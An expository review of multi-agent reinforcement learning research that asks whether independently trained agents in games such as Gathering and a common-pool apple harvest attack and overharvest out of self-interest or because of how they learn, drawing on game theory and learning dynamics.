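# Why independently trained agents attack and overharvest: self-interest or a product of how they learn

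## The dispute and what would count as evidence

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs, called agents, learn in the same environment. When each agent learns only from its own reward, the agents often attack one another or use up a resource they all need, even though every one of them would earn more if they all held back. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the agents have learned what best serves their own interests in such a situation. Others think the agents learn badly, and that a self-interested agent with a better way of learning would behave differently.

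The standard example of attack comes from Gathering, a game that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two agents walk around a grid and pick up apples, which are worth 1 each and grow back some time after being taken. Each agent also has a beam, and two hits put the other agent out of the game for a while. A hit earns no reward, so its only use is to leave the shooter alone with the apples. The agents learned to shoot when apples were scarce.

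The standard example of overharvesting is a game with more players. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put a group of agents in a field of apples that regrow only near remaining apples. An empty spot with more than four apples close by has a one in ten chance of regrowing at each step. With one or two apples close by, the chance drops to one in a hundred, and with none it is zero until the game restarts. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch therefore stops regrowth there for every agent, including itself. For part of training, the agents stripped the whole map this way.

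### How the agents learn

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the agent's expected discounted return,

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, E stands for the average over chance events, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A γ close to 1 makes a patient agent. Both apple games used 0.99 by default, at which a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. At 0.9 it would keep less than a hundredth of one per cent.

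The agents in both games used Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it will get if it takes action a in situation s and follows its best estimates from then on. After each step it shifts the estimate part of the way towards what the step revealed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and α sets the size of the shift. The agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Without these random actions, called exploration noise, it would never discover what untried actions yield. In both games ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over training, and the beam was one of eight actions. Even at the end of training, an agent whose estimates never favoured the beam would fire it about once in 80 steps, or about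 a dozen times in an episode of 1,000 steps.

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's numerical parameters, θ. The learner estimates, usually from many sampled games, which small change in θ would raise its return, and takes a step in that direction.

With several agents the setting becomes a Markov game. At each step every agent chooses an action, and the joint choice determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. In the apple games each agent observes only a window of the grid. An independent learner deals with all this in the simplest possible way: it trains on its own observations and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment, along with the walls and the apples. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, give the policy-gradient rule for such an agent, which they call a naive learner:

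θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇V¹(θ¹, θ²), with the gradient ∇ taken over θ¹ only

Agent 1 updates its parameters θ¹ by a step of size δ in the direction that would raise its return V¹ if agent 2's parameters θ² stayed fixed. But agent 2 updates θ² in the same way at the same time, so θ² has changed by the time agent 1's step takes effect.

### Social dilemmas, from single moves to whole policies

In the simplest social dilemma two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward); if both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

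- R > P, so that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S, so that a cooperator prefers a cooperative partner to an exploitative one.
- 2R > T + S. As Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024) explain in their survey *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, this stops two players from doing just as well by taking turns to exploit each other.
- Either T > R, which gives a motive of greed, or P > S, which gives a motive of fear, or both.

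The prisoner's dilemma, with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, has both motives, greed and fear. Defecting yields 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Stag Hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, has only fear, because a player who expects cooperation does best to cooperate. Defection is therefore not always the rational choice in a social dilemma, and repeated play further increases the number of possible equilibria.

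No single action in Gathering amounts to defecting. An agent may fire a stray shot, or approach its rival only to reach an apple. Leibo and colleagues therefore classify whole policies. They measure some behaviour, such as how often a policy fires the beam, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and the rest as neither. They then play the policies against each other and record the long-run returns. Two cooperative policies give R, two defecting policies give P, and a mixed pair gives S and T. A Markov game and its two sets of policies form a sequential social dilemma if these returns satisfy the four conditions from at least one starting state.

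This is a sensible definition, but it can't settle whether defection is rational. The resulting table, an empirical payoff matrix, compares only the policies included in it. If attackers earn more than peaceful agents against both kinds of opponent, attacking is the better of those two policies. But the matrix omits an opponent that stays peaceful until fired at, and a habitual attacker might well earn less against that opponent.

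### Who blames self-interest and who blames the training

Perolat and colleagues apply an old economic argument from self-interest to common resources. Each agent keeps the whole benefit of what it takes but bears only a share of the damage. Suppose that leaving one apple would let three more grow, and that twelve equally quick agents will compete for them. An agent that leaves the apple gives up one apple and can expect to get a quarter of an apple back. Foresight does not help it much, because one agent's restraint will not save a patch that eleven others keep harvesting. Perolat and colleagues conclude that taking more is typically a dominant choice, meaning that it is better for the agent whatever the others do.

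Recent papers still use this vocabulary. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) introduces social dilemmas as cases where individually rational behaviour can lead to collectively inefficient outcomes. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) credits Leibo and colleagues with showing that independent agents converge to defection even when mutual cooperation yields higher welfare. This overstates their finding, because the agents in Gathering fired less where apples were plentiful. Leibo and colleagues also describe independence as a kind of bounded rationality, not ideal rationality, because the agents do not reason about one another's learning.

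Foerster and colleagues try to correct the same neglect. Naive learners treat the other agent as a static part of the environment, which they call a "well-known shortcoming". In their experiments, such learners nearly always ended up defecting in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet repeatedly. Their method, LOLA, has each agent account for how its behaviour affects the other's next learning step. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly cooperated, with the same selfish rewards.

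Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) write in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that ordinary reinforcement learning among several learners relies on an "invalid stationarity assumption", and they blame this assumption for poor behaviour in social dilemmas. They also dispute standard game theory's account of rationality, which prescribes defection in the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that cooperation is rational when two copies of one agent play each other, because each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. Someone who accepts that argument will count some defections as mistakes that a conventional game theorist would count as correct.

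Two experiments suggest that a selfish reward doesn't determine the outcome by itself. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that independent learners with a memory of the whole game defected when they trained only against each other, but cooperated when half of their games were against a varied pool of fixed strategies. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated selfish learners that settled on permanent defection when all learned at the same rate, and on a forgiving version of tit-for-tat when their rates varied. But both experiments used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, so they don't show that an agent competing with eleven others for the last apple has any selfish reason to leave it.

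### Describing learners and improving them

Some of this disagreement is about purpose. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complained that researchers in the field pursued several aims and often left them unstated. Researchers with a descriptive aim ask how natural agents, such as people, animals or organisations, learn alongside other learners, and they succeed if their model matches the behaviour. Researchers with a prescriptive aim ask how an agent ought to learn. They succeed if the agent earns a high reward or, when one designer controls all the agents, if the whole group does.

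Leibo and colleagues and Perolat and colleagues both say their aim is descriptive. Leibo and colleagues even call the shifting environment each agent faces "a feature, not a bug", because the real situations they are modelling shift too. Foerster and colleagues, by contrast, want learners that do well. The first two teams can therefore treat a training run as a finding while Foerster and colleagues treat it as a failure, even if all three agree on the facts.

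Shoham and colleagues say that a descriptive model needs strong justification for its learning rule, which the descriptive defence only partly provides here. Leibo and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have observed brain signals like those this family of algorithms uses, but Leibo and colleagues limit their claim to whatever part of cooperation arises by habit. The claim doesn't cover a fishing community whose members bargain and anticipate each other's reactions. Neither aim settles the factual question of whether an agent rewarded only for its own apples would still attack or overharvest if it learned competently.

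### Four ways in which training could cause defection

The most frequently cited cause is non-stationarity, which means that an agent's environment changes as the other agents learn. Under suitable conditions, Q-learning converges on the best policy for a fixed environment, but this guarantee does not apply when other agents are also learning. Two errors can result. The agent's estimates may be out of date because they come from games against opponents that have since changed. The agent may also overlook its own influence on what the others learn. Shoham and colleagues illustrate the second error with a small game. One player chooses Up or Down, and the other chooses Left or Right. Down always gives the first player a higher payoff, 2 instead of 1 against Left and 4 instead of 3 against Right, so a learner that treats its opponent as fixed has no reason to choose Up. But the second player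 does better by answering Down with Left and Up with Right. If the second player adapts, the first player ends up with 2 a round by always playing Down and 3 by always playing Up.

Exploration noise may also cause attacks and overharvesting, since agents acting at random sometimes shoot peaceful neighbours or eat apples that a careful agent would leave. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes a less direct effect in two Q-learners playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the other player mostly defects, a learner's occasional experiments confirm that defecting is best, so it keeps defecting. But noise does not always push towards defection, because learners also need to experiment to break this pattern. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) let selfish Q-learners choose whom to play with. Too little exploration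 hindered the population from reaching cooperation, while more exploration moved it through the stages of learning faster but led to less cooperation overall.

Credit assignment means working out which earlier action, or which agent's action, caused a reward. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets its point at once. The harm comes later, when new apples fail to appear. By then the agent may be somewhere else, and several other agents will have helped to cause the loss. Anastassacos and colleagues stress that a learner can value defecting correctly only if its training experience includes the consequences, and consequences that run through other agents' learning are hard to capture there. In their experiments, Q-learners defected when pairing was random. When they could choose partners, so that defectors risked losing future games, most of them came to play something like tit-for-tat.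 Partner choice makes the consequences of defection visible to the learner, but it also makes them worse, so the change in behavior could come from better credit assignment or simply from different incentives.

Myopic discounting is the easiest cause to quantify. Suppose that an apple left alone now will give the agent two apples 50 steps later. At γ = 0.99 those two are worth about 1.2 apples now, so waiting is better than eating. At γ = 0.9 they are worth about 0.01. But overharvesting at a low γ may not be a product of training at all, because γ is part of what the agent maximises, and an agent with γ = 0.9 that eats the last apple does well by its own objective. The result is an artefact only if the designer meant the agent to maximise reward over the whole episode and chose a low γ for convenience. Greater patience does not necessarily reduce aggression, either. A shot in Gathering takes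 time now and brings a benefit later, and Leibo and colleagues found that their more patient agents defected more readily.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Several of these causes could operate together. An experimenter can separate them by changing the set-up and measuring defection, but most of the available changes affect more than one cause. Training an agent alone, for example, removes its rivals, the non-stationarity they cause and the sharing of the resource. When Perolat and colleagues did this on a small map, the agent learned to harvest sustainably. That counts against the idea that delay, or a γ of 0.99, is enough to prevent restraint. It doesn't help decide between self-interest and non-stationarity, since both explanations predict it.

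Removing exploration has a similar complication. In one version of their experiment, Foerster and colleagues calculated each learner's return exactly from the two policies instead of sampling games, and the naive learners still defected. Exact calculation removes both exploration noise and uncertainty about which action within a game caused which reward. Neither is therefore necessary for defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, though either might still matter in a game where agents move around a map collecting apples. A team reward, which combines everyone's earnings and gives each agent the same amount, removes the motive to defect but also makes credit harder to assign, because each agent's reward now depends on what all the others do.

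The two forms of non-stationarity also need separate treatment. An agent that ignores its influence on others is still pursuing its self-interest, but it assumes its opponents are fixed, so most of the tests below can't distinguish this case from self-interest proper. The test that can is to let the agents account for each other's learning. If the agents then cooperate with their rewards unchanged, self-interest did not require them to defect.

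Each entry shows what should happen to defection if its column's explanation were the only cause. The row on training an agent alone covers only overharvesting, because a lone agent has no one to attack.

| Change | Self-interest | Non-stationarity | Exploration noise | Credit-assignment failure | Myopic discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the co-players | Stays wherever defecting is the best response to the frozen policies | Outdated estimates: falls. Ignored influence: stays | Falls only as far as the frozen agents stop acting at random | Stays, perhaps weaker | Stays |
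| Remove exploration | Stays | Stays | Falls | Stays, unless exact returns replace sampled ones | Stays |
| Train an agent alone | Ends | Ends | Weakens, with one source of random actions left | Stays if delay was the difficulty; ends if the difficulty was telling agents' effects apart | Stays |
| Raise γ | Attack may rise; overharvest stays if others would take what the agent leaves | Stays | Stays | Stays or grows, as longer returns are harder to trace | Falls |
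| Pay a team reward | Falls sharply | Outdated estimates: stays. Ignored influence: falls | Stays | Stays or grows | Stays |
| Let agents account for each other's learning | Stays, if defecting really is best for the agent | Falls | Stays | Falls only for effects that run through others' learning | Stays |

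## What a self-interested agent should do according to game theory

### Three meanings of rational

Game theorists judge a selfish policy by several standards, and an agent that attacks or overharvests may meet one and fail another. The least demanding standard is the best response. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) defines a best response to another player's policy as one that no alternative would beat on discounted return, starting from any state that play between the two reaches. This standard takes the other player's policy as given, even if it is a bad one. Firing at a rival may therefore be a best response whether the rival fires on sight or never fires back.

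In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the other players' policies, so no player can gain by changing its policy alone. All of them might still gain by changing together. In Stag Hunt, for example, each player does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, but both players would gain by switching together from defection to cooperation.

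Two players that settle on mutual defection in Stag Hunt get 1 each instead of 4. To call these players irrational is to use a stricter standard, under which agents must choose well among equilibria. This standard is hard to apply to a single agent, because neither player can bring about the better equilibrium alone. In some games the players don't even agree on which equilibrium is better. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) discusses one such game, chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each driver prefers the equilibrium where the other one swerves, and if both hold out for it they crash.

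These standards all lead to defection in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because defecting is the best response to anything the other player does and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. When the same players meet repeatedly, the standards lead to different choices.

### Cooperation and defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. In a single round, defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

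Now suppose the game never ends and both players follow a rule of permanent retaliation, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. A player considering defection compares its return from defecting with its return from continuing to cooperate.

Keep cooperating: −1 − γ − γ² − … = −1/(1 − γ)

Defect now and face defection from then on: 0 − 2γ − 2γ² − … = −2γ/(1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when −1 ≥ −2γ, or γ ≥ 1/2. At 0.96, the value Foerster and colleagues used, cooperating yields −25 and defecting yields −48. The threat is also credible, because once either player defects, each expects the other to defect in every later round, and the best response to that is to defect.

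The threshold is 1/2 because, in this game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A favour returned one round later is worth 2γ, which makes up for that loss only if γ is at least 1/2.

Always defecting is also an equilibrium. Against a partner that defects no matter what, a player that cooperates in some round gets −3 instead of −2 in that round, with no effect on later rounds. This is true for every discount factor γ, including the 0.99 of the apple games. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold, where constant defection is the only equilibrium when γ is below 1/2. Above the threshold, there are also cooperative equilibria, but constant defection is still an equilibrium.

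Foerster and colleagues identify tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, as another equilibrium of the repeated game. Lerer and Peysakhovich disagree because the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. But against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns the same −1 a round as playing tit-for-tat, so neither player can gain by switching when γ is at least 1/2. Their objection is stronger when players make mistakes, as learners that explore at random constantly do. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, the two take turns defecting from then on, and for γ above 1/2 the injured player would do better to ignore the defection.

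### The folk theorem

Cooperation and constant defection are two of very many equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin set out the general result, which game theorists call the folk theorem. It relies on a player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest average payoff the other players can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the minimax payoff is −2, because a player can always defect, and the worst the other can then do is defect too.

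The theorem applies to any combination of average payoffs that the players could produce by some pattern of joint play and that gives each of them more than its minimax payoff. If the players discount the future little enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those payoffs. The proof extends permanent retaliation. All players follow the agreed pattern until one departs from it, and the others then hold that player to its minimax payoff forever. Departing brings a brief gain and a permanent loss, and the loss is larger when γ is close enough to 1.

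Some of these equilibria are quite unfair. If one player cooperates in every round while the other defects in two rounds out of every five, the first averages −1.8 and the second −0.6. Permanent mutual defection would give the first player −2, so a sufficiently patient player does better to accept the unfair arrangement than to trigger it. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) restates the theorem for players that care only about their long-run average payoff, and in that version a computer program can carry out every strategy required.

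Self-interest alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome. Perfectly selfish, patient learners could defect forever, but they could also cooperate forever, so selfishness can't be the whole explanation when they defect. As Wolfe and Plotkin point out, the theorem doesn't specify which equilibrium the players will reach, and that depends on how they learn.

The apple games are not strictly repeated games, because what agents do now changes the map on which they play later. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the folk theorem to stochastic games, also called Markov games. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) describes the condition behind this extension, irreducibility, which means that no single player can prevent play from reaching any given state. The payoffs that very patient players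 can achieve then no longer depend on the current state. If one player can cause an irreversible change, a single deviation can permanently alter what everyone can earn, and the equilibria may look very different from those of a repeated game.

Strictly speaking, every grid game breaks this condition, because an agent can stay on its square. That probably matters little in Gathering, where apples grow back and agents return after a hit. It matters more in the commons game, where an agent that eats the last apple in a patch leaves the group with fewer apples to harvest until the episode ends. Fudenberg and Yamamoto also assume that every player observes the state, but agents in both apple games see only part of the map. Restraint could still be an equilibrium of the commons game, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

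### When the players know which round is the last

The argument for cooperation depends on players being able to punish defection in later rounds. Suppose both players know they will meet exactly 100 times. In round 100 there is no later round, so each does best to defect. In round 99 both know they will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so they gain nothing by cooperating and defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin note that constant defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed last round, however distant that round is.

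This argument, called backward induction, holds only if each player is certain that the other is selfish and will follow the reasoning all the way. Suppose instead that each sees a small chance that the other is a committed retaliator, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good, even against its own interest. A selfish player then has a reason to cooperate through much of a long game, since an early defection would end the other's cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that one can approximate any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing the right kind of irrationality, however small its probability.

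Backward induction also relies on the last round having only one equilibrium. If it has several, players can reward earlier cooperation by ending on a good one and punish defection by ending on a bad one. They can't do this in the prisoner's dilemma, because the one-shot game has only one equilibrium. *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon* (Marlats, 2015) proves a folk theorem for long but finite stochastic games under a similar assumption. The equilibrium payoffs must include one combination that is available in every state and, for each player, another that gives that player less.

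The argument may not apply to the trained agents. Episodes in the commons game last 1,000 steps, so there is a last step, but an agent could reason backwards from it only if it knew how many steps remained. The agents of Perolat and colleagues act on their current view of the map, which doesn't show this. Lerer and Peysakhovich avoided the problem in Coins, a game described below, by ending each training game at random, after 500 steps on average. The game therefore had a probability of about 0.998 of continuing after each step, which works much like a high discount factor.

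### When an agent can't remember

To reward past cooperation, an agent needs some memory of earlier rounds. Foerster and colleagues let their agents remember only the previous round. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible results of that round. Such a policy can express both tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation.

Without a record of past rounds, an agent's policy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a single number, the probability of cooperating in any round. Lowering this number earns the agent more in every round and doesn't affect the other player's choices, because the other player can't remember what happened. Constant defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The folk theorem doesn't apply because it relies on threats to punish defection, which these agents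 cannot carry out.

This limit applies to the founding experiments. Foerster and colleagues describe the networks of Leibo and colleagues as feedforward, meaning they keep no internal record from one step to the next. Perolat and colleagues also trained policies that depend only on the current observation. Lerer and Peysakhovich conclude that in their own two games, agents without memory cannot maintain cooperation if they see only the current screen.

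Restraint is a little easier to sustain in the apple games, because the map keeps traces of the past. A bare patch shows that somebody overharvested, so an agent could harvest gently while a patch is full and strip it once it gets thin. This rule acts as a sort of threat and requires no memory. But a bare patch doesn't show who stripped it, so the punishment would fall on everyone nearby.

A memoryless agent that defects may be doing the best it can with the policies available to it. One could then attribute the defection to the designer's choice of network rather than to self-interest or poor learning. Memory makes reciprocity possible but does not make it likely. Lerer and Peysakhovich observe that the equilibria in which both players always defect remain even when agents have memory.

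### Why one more apple is worth taking

For overharvesting, the case from self-interest rests on the argument of Perolat and colleagues that a harvester keeps the whole apple but bears only a share of the damage. A short formula shows when that argument holds. Suppose that taking one apple costs the group k future apples, counted at their discounted value. If n equally quick agents harvest the area, the harvester bears about k/n of that loss, so it gains by taking the apple whenever

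1 > k/n, or in other words n > k.

A self-interested agent harvesting alone should leave an apple if taking it would prevent more than one future apple from growing. With twelve agents, the threshold rises to twelve, because each agent can expect to get only a twelfth of the future apples.

The size of k depends on how full the patch is. If an agent takes one of five apples around an empty spot in the commons game, the average wait for a new apple there rises only from 10 to 20 steps. Picking from a full patch therefore does little harm, but eating the last apple ends regrowth and may do a great deal of harm.

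The last apple is therefore an awkward case for Perolat and colleagues' claim that taking more is typically dominant. Four empty spots, each with more than four apples nearby, together produce about 40 new apples in 100 steps if the agents harvest only what regrows. If saving the last apple would let a patch recover to that level, k could be well above twelve, and then even one agent among twelve would gain by leaving it. An agent would take the apple mostly because it expects another agent to eat it a moment later, in which case leaving it saves nothing. So overharvesting is a best response to greedy neighbours, but may not be to careful ones. The last apple may be closer to Stag Hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma, with a good equilibrium that no agent can reach alone.

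The marginal argument also assumes that the other agents' behaviour is fixed. If their future restraint depended on the harvester's restraint now, the harvester would lose more than a twelfth of the lost regrowth by taking an extra apple, because it would also lose the benefit of their restraint. People do sustain this kind of mutual restraint in real commons. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) contrasts the classical prediction that rational individuals will exhaust a shared resource with repeated findings that human groups organise themselves to preserve it, though the conditions for success may be more demanding when the stakes are higher. Human groups can bargain and identify offenders, but the agents in the commons game have no comparable means.

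### Testing for a best response

Whether a trained agent is playing a best response is something an experimenter can check directly. The procedure is to take a group of trained agents, freeze the policies of all but one, and train a new agent from scratch in the vacant place with the same selfish reward. *Approximate exploitability* (2020), which deals with games where one player's gain is the other's loss, explains why this is feasible. Once the others are frozen, the new agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and standard reinforcement learning can look for the best policy. In a social dilemma the quantity of interest is

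gap = return of the new agent − return of the agent it replaced,

with both returns measured against the same frozen co-players.

A large gap means that the original agent was failing to serve its own interest, even with the other agents' policies held fixed. If the gap is close to zero whichever agent is replaced, the group is in equilibrium among the policies that this kind of training can find. A true best response might still earn more than the new agent does, because the new agent usually has the same network and learning method as the old one and may miss an improvement for the same reason.

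Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a version of this test in Coins. Two players move around a five-by-five board where coins appear in two colours, one for each player. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2. Players trained selfishly against each other learned to grab every coin. The researchers then froze one player, the "teacher", and trained a new selfish learner against it. Against a teacher that always cooperated, the learner grabbed all the coins it could. It learned to do the same against a selfish teacher, but much more slowly, because the skilled teacher took most coins before the beginner could reach them. Stopping the test too early would therefore have underestimated what the learner could eventually earn.

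The third teacher used a form of tit-for-tat that Lerer and Peysakhovich built for multi-step games. It estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from full cooperation. When the total passes a threshold, it plays the selfish policy long enough to wipe out the gain, then returns to cooperating. With this teacher, the learner came to cooperate. Likewise, in their tournament, always cooperating earned a player 58 points less than playing selfishly when its partner was selfishly trained, but 33 points more when its partner played tit-for-tat.

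These results support the view that grabbing every coin is a best response to a player that does the same. They also show that the learner could learn to cooperate when its partner made cooperation worthwhile, which neither agent in the selfish pair did for the other.

A gap of zero doesn't show that the agents have found the best equilibrium. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of independent learners on a grid version of Stag Hunt. Two agents that reached the stag together got 25 each, an agent that reached it alone lost 1, and a plant was worth 2. They built eight variants of the game with different amounts of randomness. In three of the four where the stag moved at random, the agents learned to gather plants almost exclusively, and neither longer training nor a search over training settings changed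 this.

Yasir and colleagues then trained agents without any reward for plants, and these agents kept hunting when returned to the original game. In one variant, two such hunters averaged about 15 each, compared with about 2 for two gatherers. A hunter paired with a gatherer got only about 0.5, so a gatherer had nothing to gain by switching to hunting on its own. Yasir and colleagues infer from these payoffs that the gatherers were in equilibrium, but they did not train a new agent against them to check. The inference is plausible because the gatherers already earned nearly the full 2 that a plant offers, and a newcomer could earn more only if a gatherer happened to help it catch the stag.

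A single controller trained to move both agents and maximise their combined reward did about as poorly in the same three variants, although it had no conflict of interest to overcome and no partner to distrust. At least part of the difficulty was therefore in learning how to catch a randomly moving stag, rather than in selfish caution. Even when two agents are in an equilibrium, they may be there because they learned badly.

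Freezing the co-players also removes any chance to influence what they learn. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) finds that mutual unconditional defection is not an equilibrium in groups that mix naive learners with agents that account for their co-players' learning. Agents that started out always defecting learned to cooperate with further training. This is because a naive learner cooperates more if its cooperation is sometimes returned, so an agent that always defects gives up the chance to teach it.

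## Learning dynamics and exploration noise in repeated games

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria, so whether selfish agents end up cooperating depends on how they learn. The game is simple enough that researchers can calculate which way a learner's strategy will shift at each step. They can also change one feature of how the agents learn without changing their rewards.

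### When a selfish learner moves towards cooperation

Wolfe and Plotkin study a version of the game in which a player can pay a cost c each round to give the other player a larger benefit b. Paying counts as cooperation and not paying as defection. A strategy consists of p, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. Wolfe and Plotkin call q forgiveness.

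The difference r = p − q measures reciprocity, or how much a player's cooperation depends on the other's last move. (Wolfe and Plotkin call r the "degree of reciprocity" and use "reciprocity" for p alone.) Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, so r = 1. A player that always cooperates and a player that always defects both have r = 0, because neither reacts to what the other does.

Suppose agent 1 plays agent 2 for a very long time. Let x₁ and x₂ be the fractions of rounds in which each cooperates. Agent 1's average payoff per round is

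π₁ = b x₂ − c x₁

Agent 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and q₂ + r₂ after a cooperation, which gives

x₂ = q₂ + r₂ x₁

and therefore

π₁ = b q₂ + (b r₂ − c) x₁

While agent 2's strategy is fixed, agent 1 can't affect the first term. In the second term, each extra unit of cooperation lowers agent 1's payoff by c and raises it by b r₂. Raising either p₁ or q₁ makes agent 1 cooperate more often, so both components of its payoff gradient have the same sign as b r₂ − c. Agent 2's reciprocity therefore determines whether agent 1's next step is towards cooperation or away from it, and agent 1's own strategy affects only the size of that step.

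With b = 1 and c = 0.5, agent 1 loses 0.05 per round by cooperating in an additional 10 per cent of rounds. If r₂ = 0, it gets nothing back and moves towards defection (b r₂ − c = −0.5). If r₂ = 0.8, agent 2 responds by cooperating in an additional 8 per cent of rounds, which gives agent 1 0.08 per round. Agent 1 then has a net gain of 0.03 per round and moves towards cooperation (b r₂ − c = 0.3).

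This calculation gives all rounds equal weight. If agent 1 discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, the returned favour is worth less because it arrives one round later, and the condition for cooperating becomes bγr₂ > c. At γ = 0.99 and c/b = 0.5, the reciprocity needed rises only from 0.5 to about 0.505. For patient agents, the co-player's reciprocity matters much more than a small increase in patience.

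A naive learner can therefore learn to cooperate, provided that its co-player's current strategy rewards cooperation.

A selfish learner has no reason to cooperate with a partner that always cooperates. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) point out in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* that two learners that begin by always cooperating will end up defecting, while two that begin with tit-for-tat will keep cooperating. Both pairs cooperate in every round at the start, so an observer could not predict from their actions alone which pair will end up defecting.

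### Equal and unequal learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with b = 1 and c = 0.5. They drew each agent's p and q at random from between 0.001 and 0.999, limits that leave every agent a small chance of error. At each learning step, every agent played every other and calculated the exact gradient of its own average payoff. All agents then moved along their gradients simultaneously, each as far as its learning rate set.

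In one run, Wolfe and Plotkin gave every agent a learning rate of 0.2. The population ended in constant defection, with payoffs close to zero. In the other run, they spread the rates evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, which kept the average at 0.2. This population approached generous tit-for-tat, which returns nearly every cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Its agents earned nearly 0.5 a round, close to the most the group could earn.

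Both populations first became less cooperative. With strategies spread evenly, the average agent had a reciprocity of zero, well below the 0.5 needed, so every agent gained by lowering both p and q. Fast learners reached the lowest values first, when slow learners had barely changed and some still had a high p.

This delay matters because agents learn something different among defectors than in a mixed population. An agent surrounded by defectors almost never sees a cooperative move, so it almost never uses p. In the extreme case where everyone else defects except by accident, Wolfe and Plotkin calculate that q falls 999 times as fast as p. The slow learners therefore stopped forgiving defection but remained willing to return cooperation, which is close to tit-for-tat.

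A few highly reciprocal agents can have a large effect. When two of them meet, one cooperative act sets off a long run of further ones, so each has a strong incentive to cooperate more. Under Wolfe and Plotkin's formula for the unforgiving stage, an agent with r = 0.9 needs only one opponent with the same reciprocity to outweigh about 42 constant defectors. If both agents have r = 0.6, the opponent doesn't outweigh even one defector. This helps explain why the population with uneven rates recovered and the equal-rate population did not. When forgiveness reached its minimum, the equal-rate population had the higher average p, but the population with uneven rates had the higher maximum.

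At this point, Wolfe and Plotkin swapped the learning rates. The population that had learned at uneven rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when all its agents switched to the same, sufficiently low rate, while the one that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection after switching to uneven rates. Uneven rates had mattered earlier, by preserving some reciprocal agents through the early decline.

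Once reciprocal agents dominate, forgiveness raises an agent's payoff because it ends the long exchanges of defection that errors would otherwise cause. Forgiveness rises until q is about 1 − c/b, or 0.5 here. At that level r equals c/b and b r − c is zero, so no agent can gain or lose by changing strategy. If agents forgave more than this, defecting would again bring a higher payoff than cooperating.

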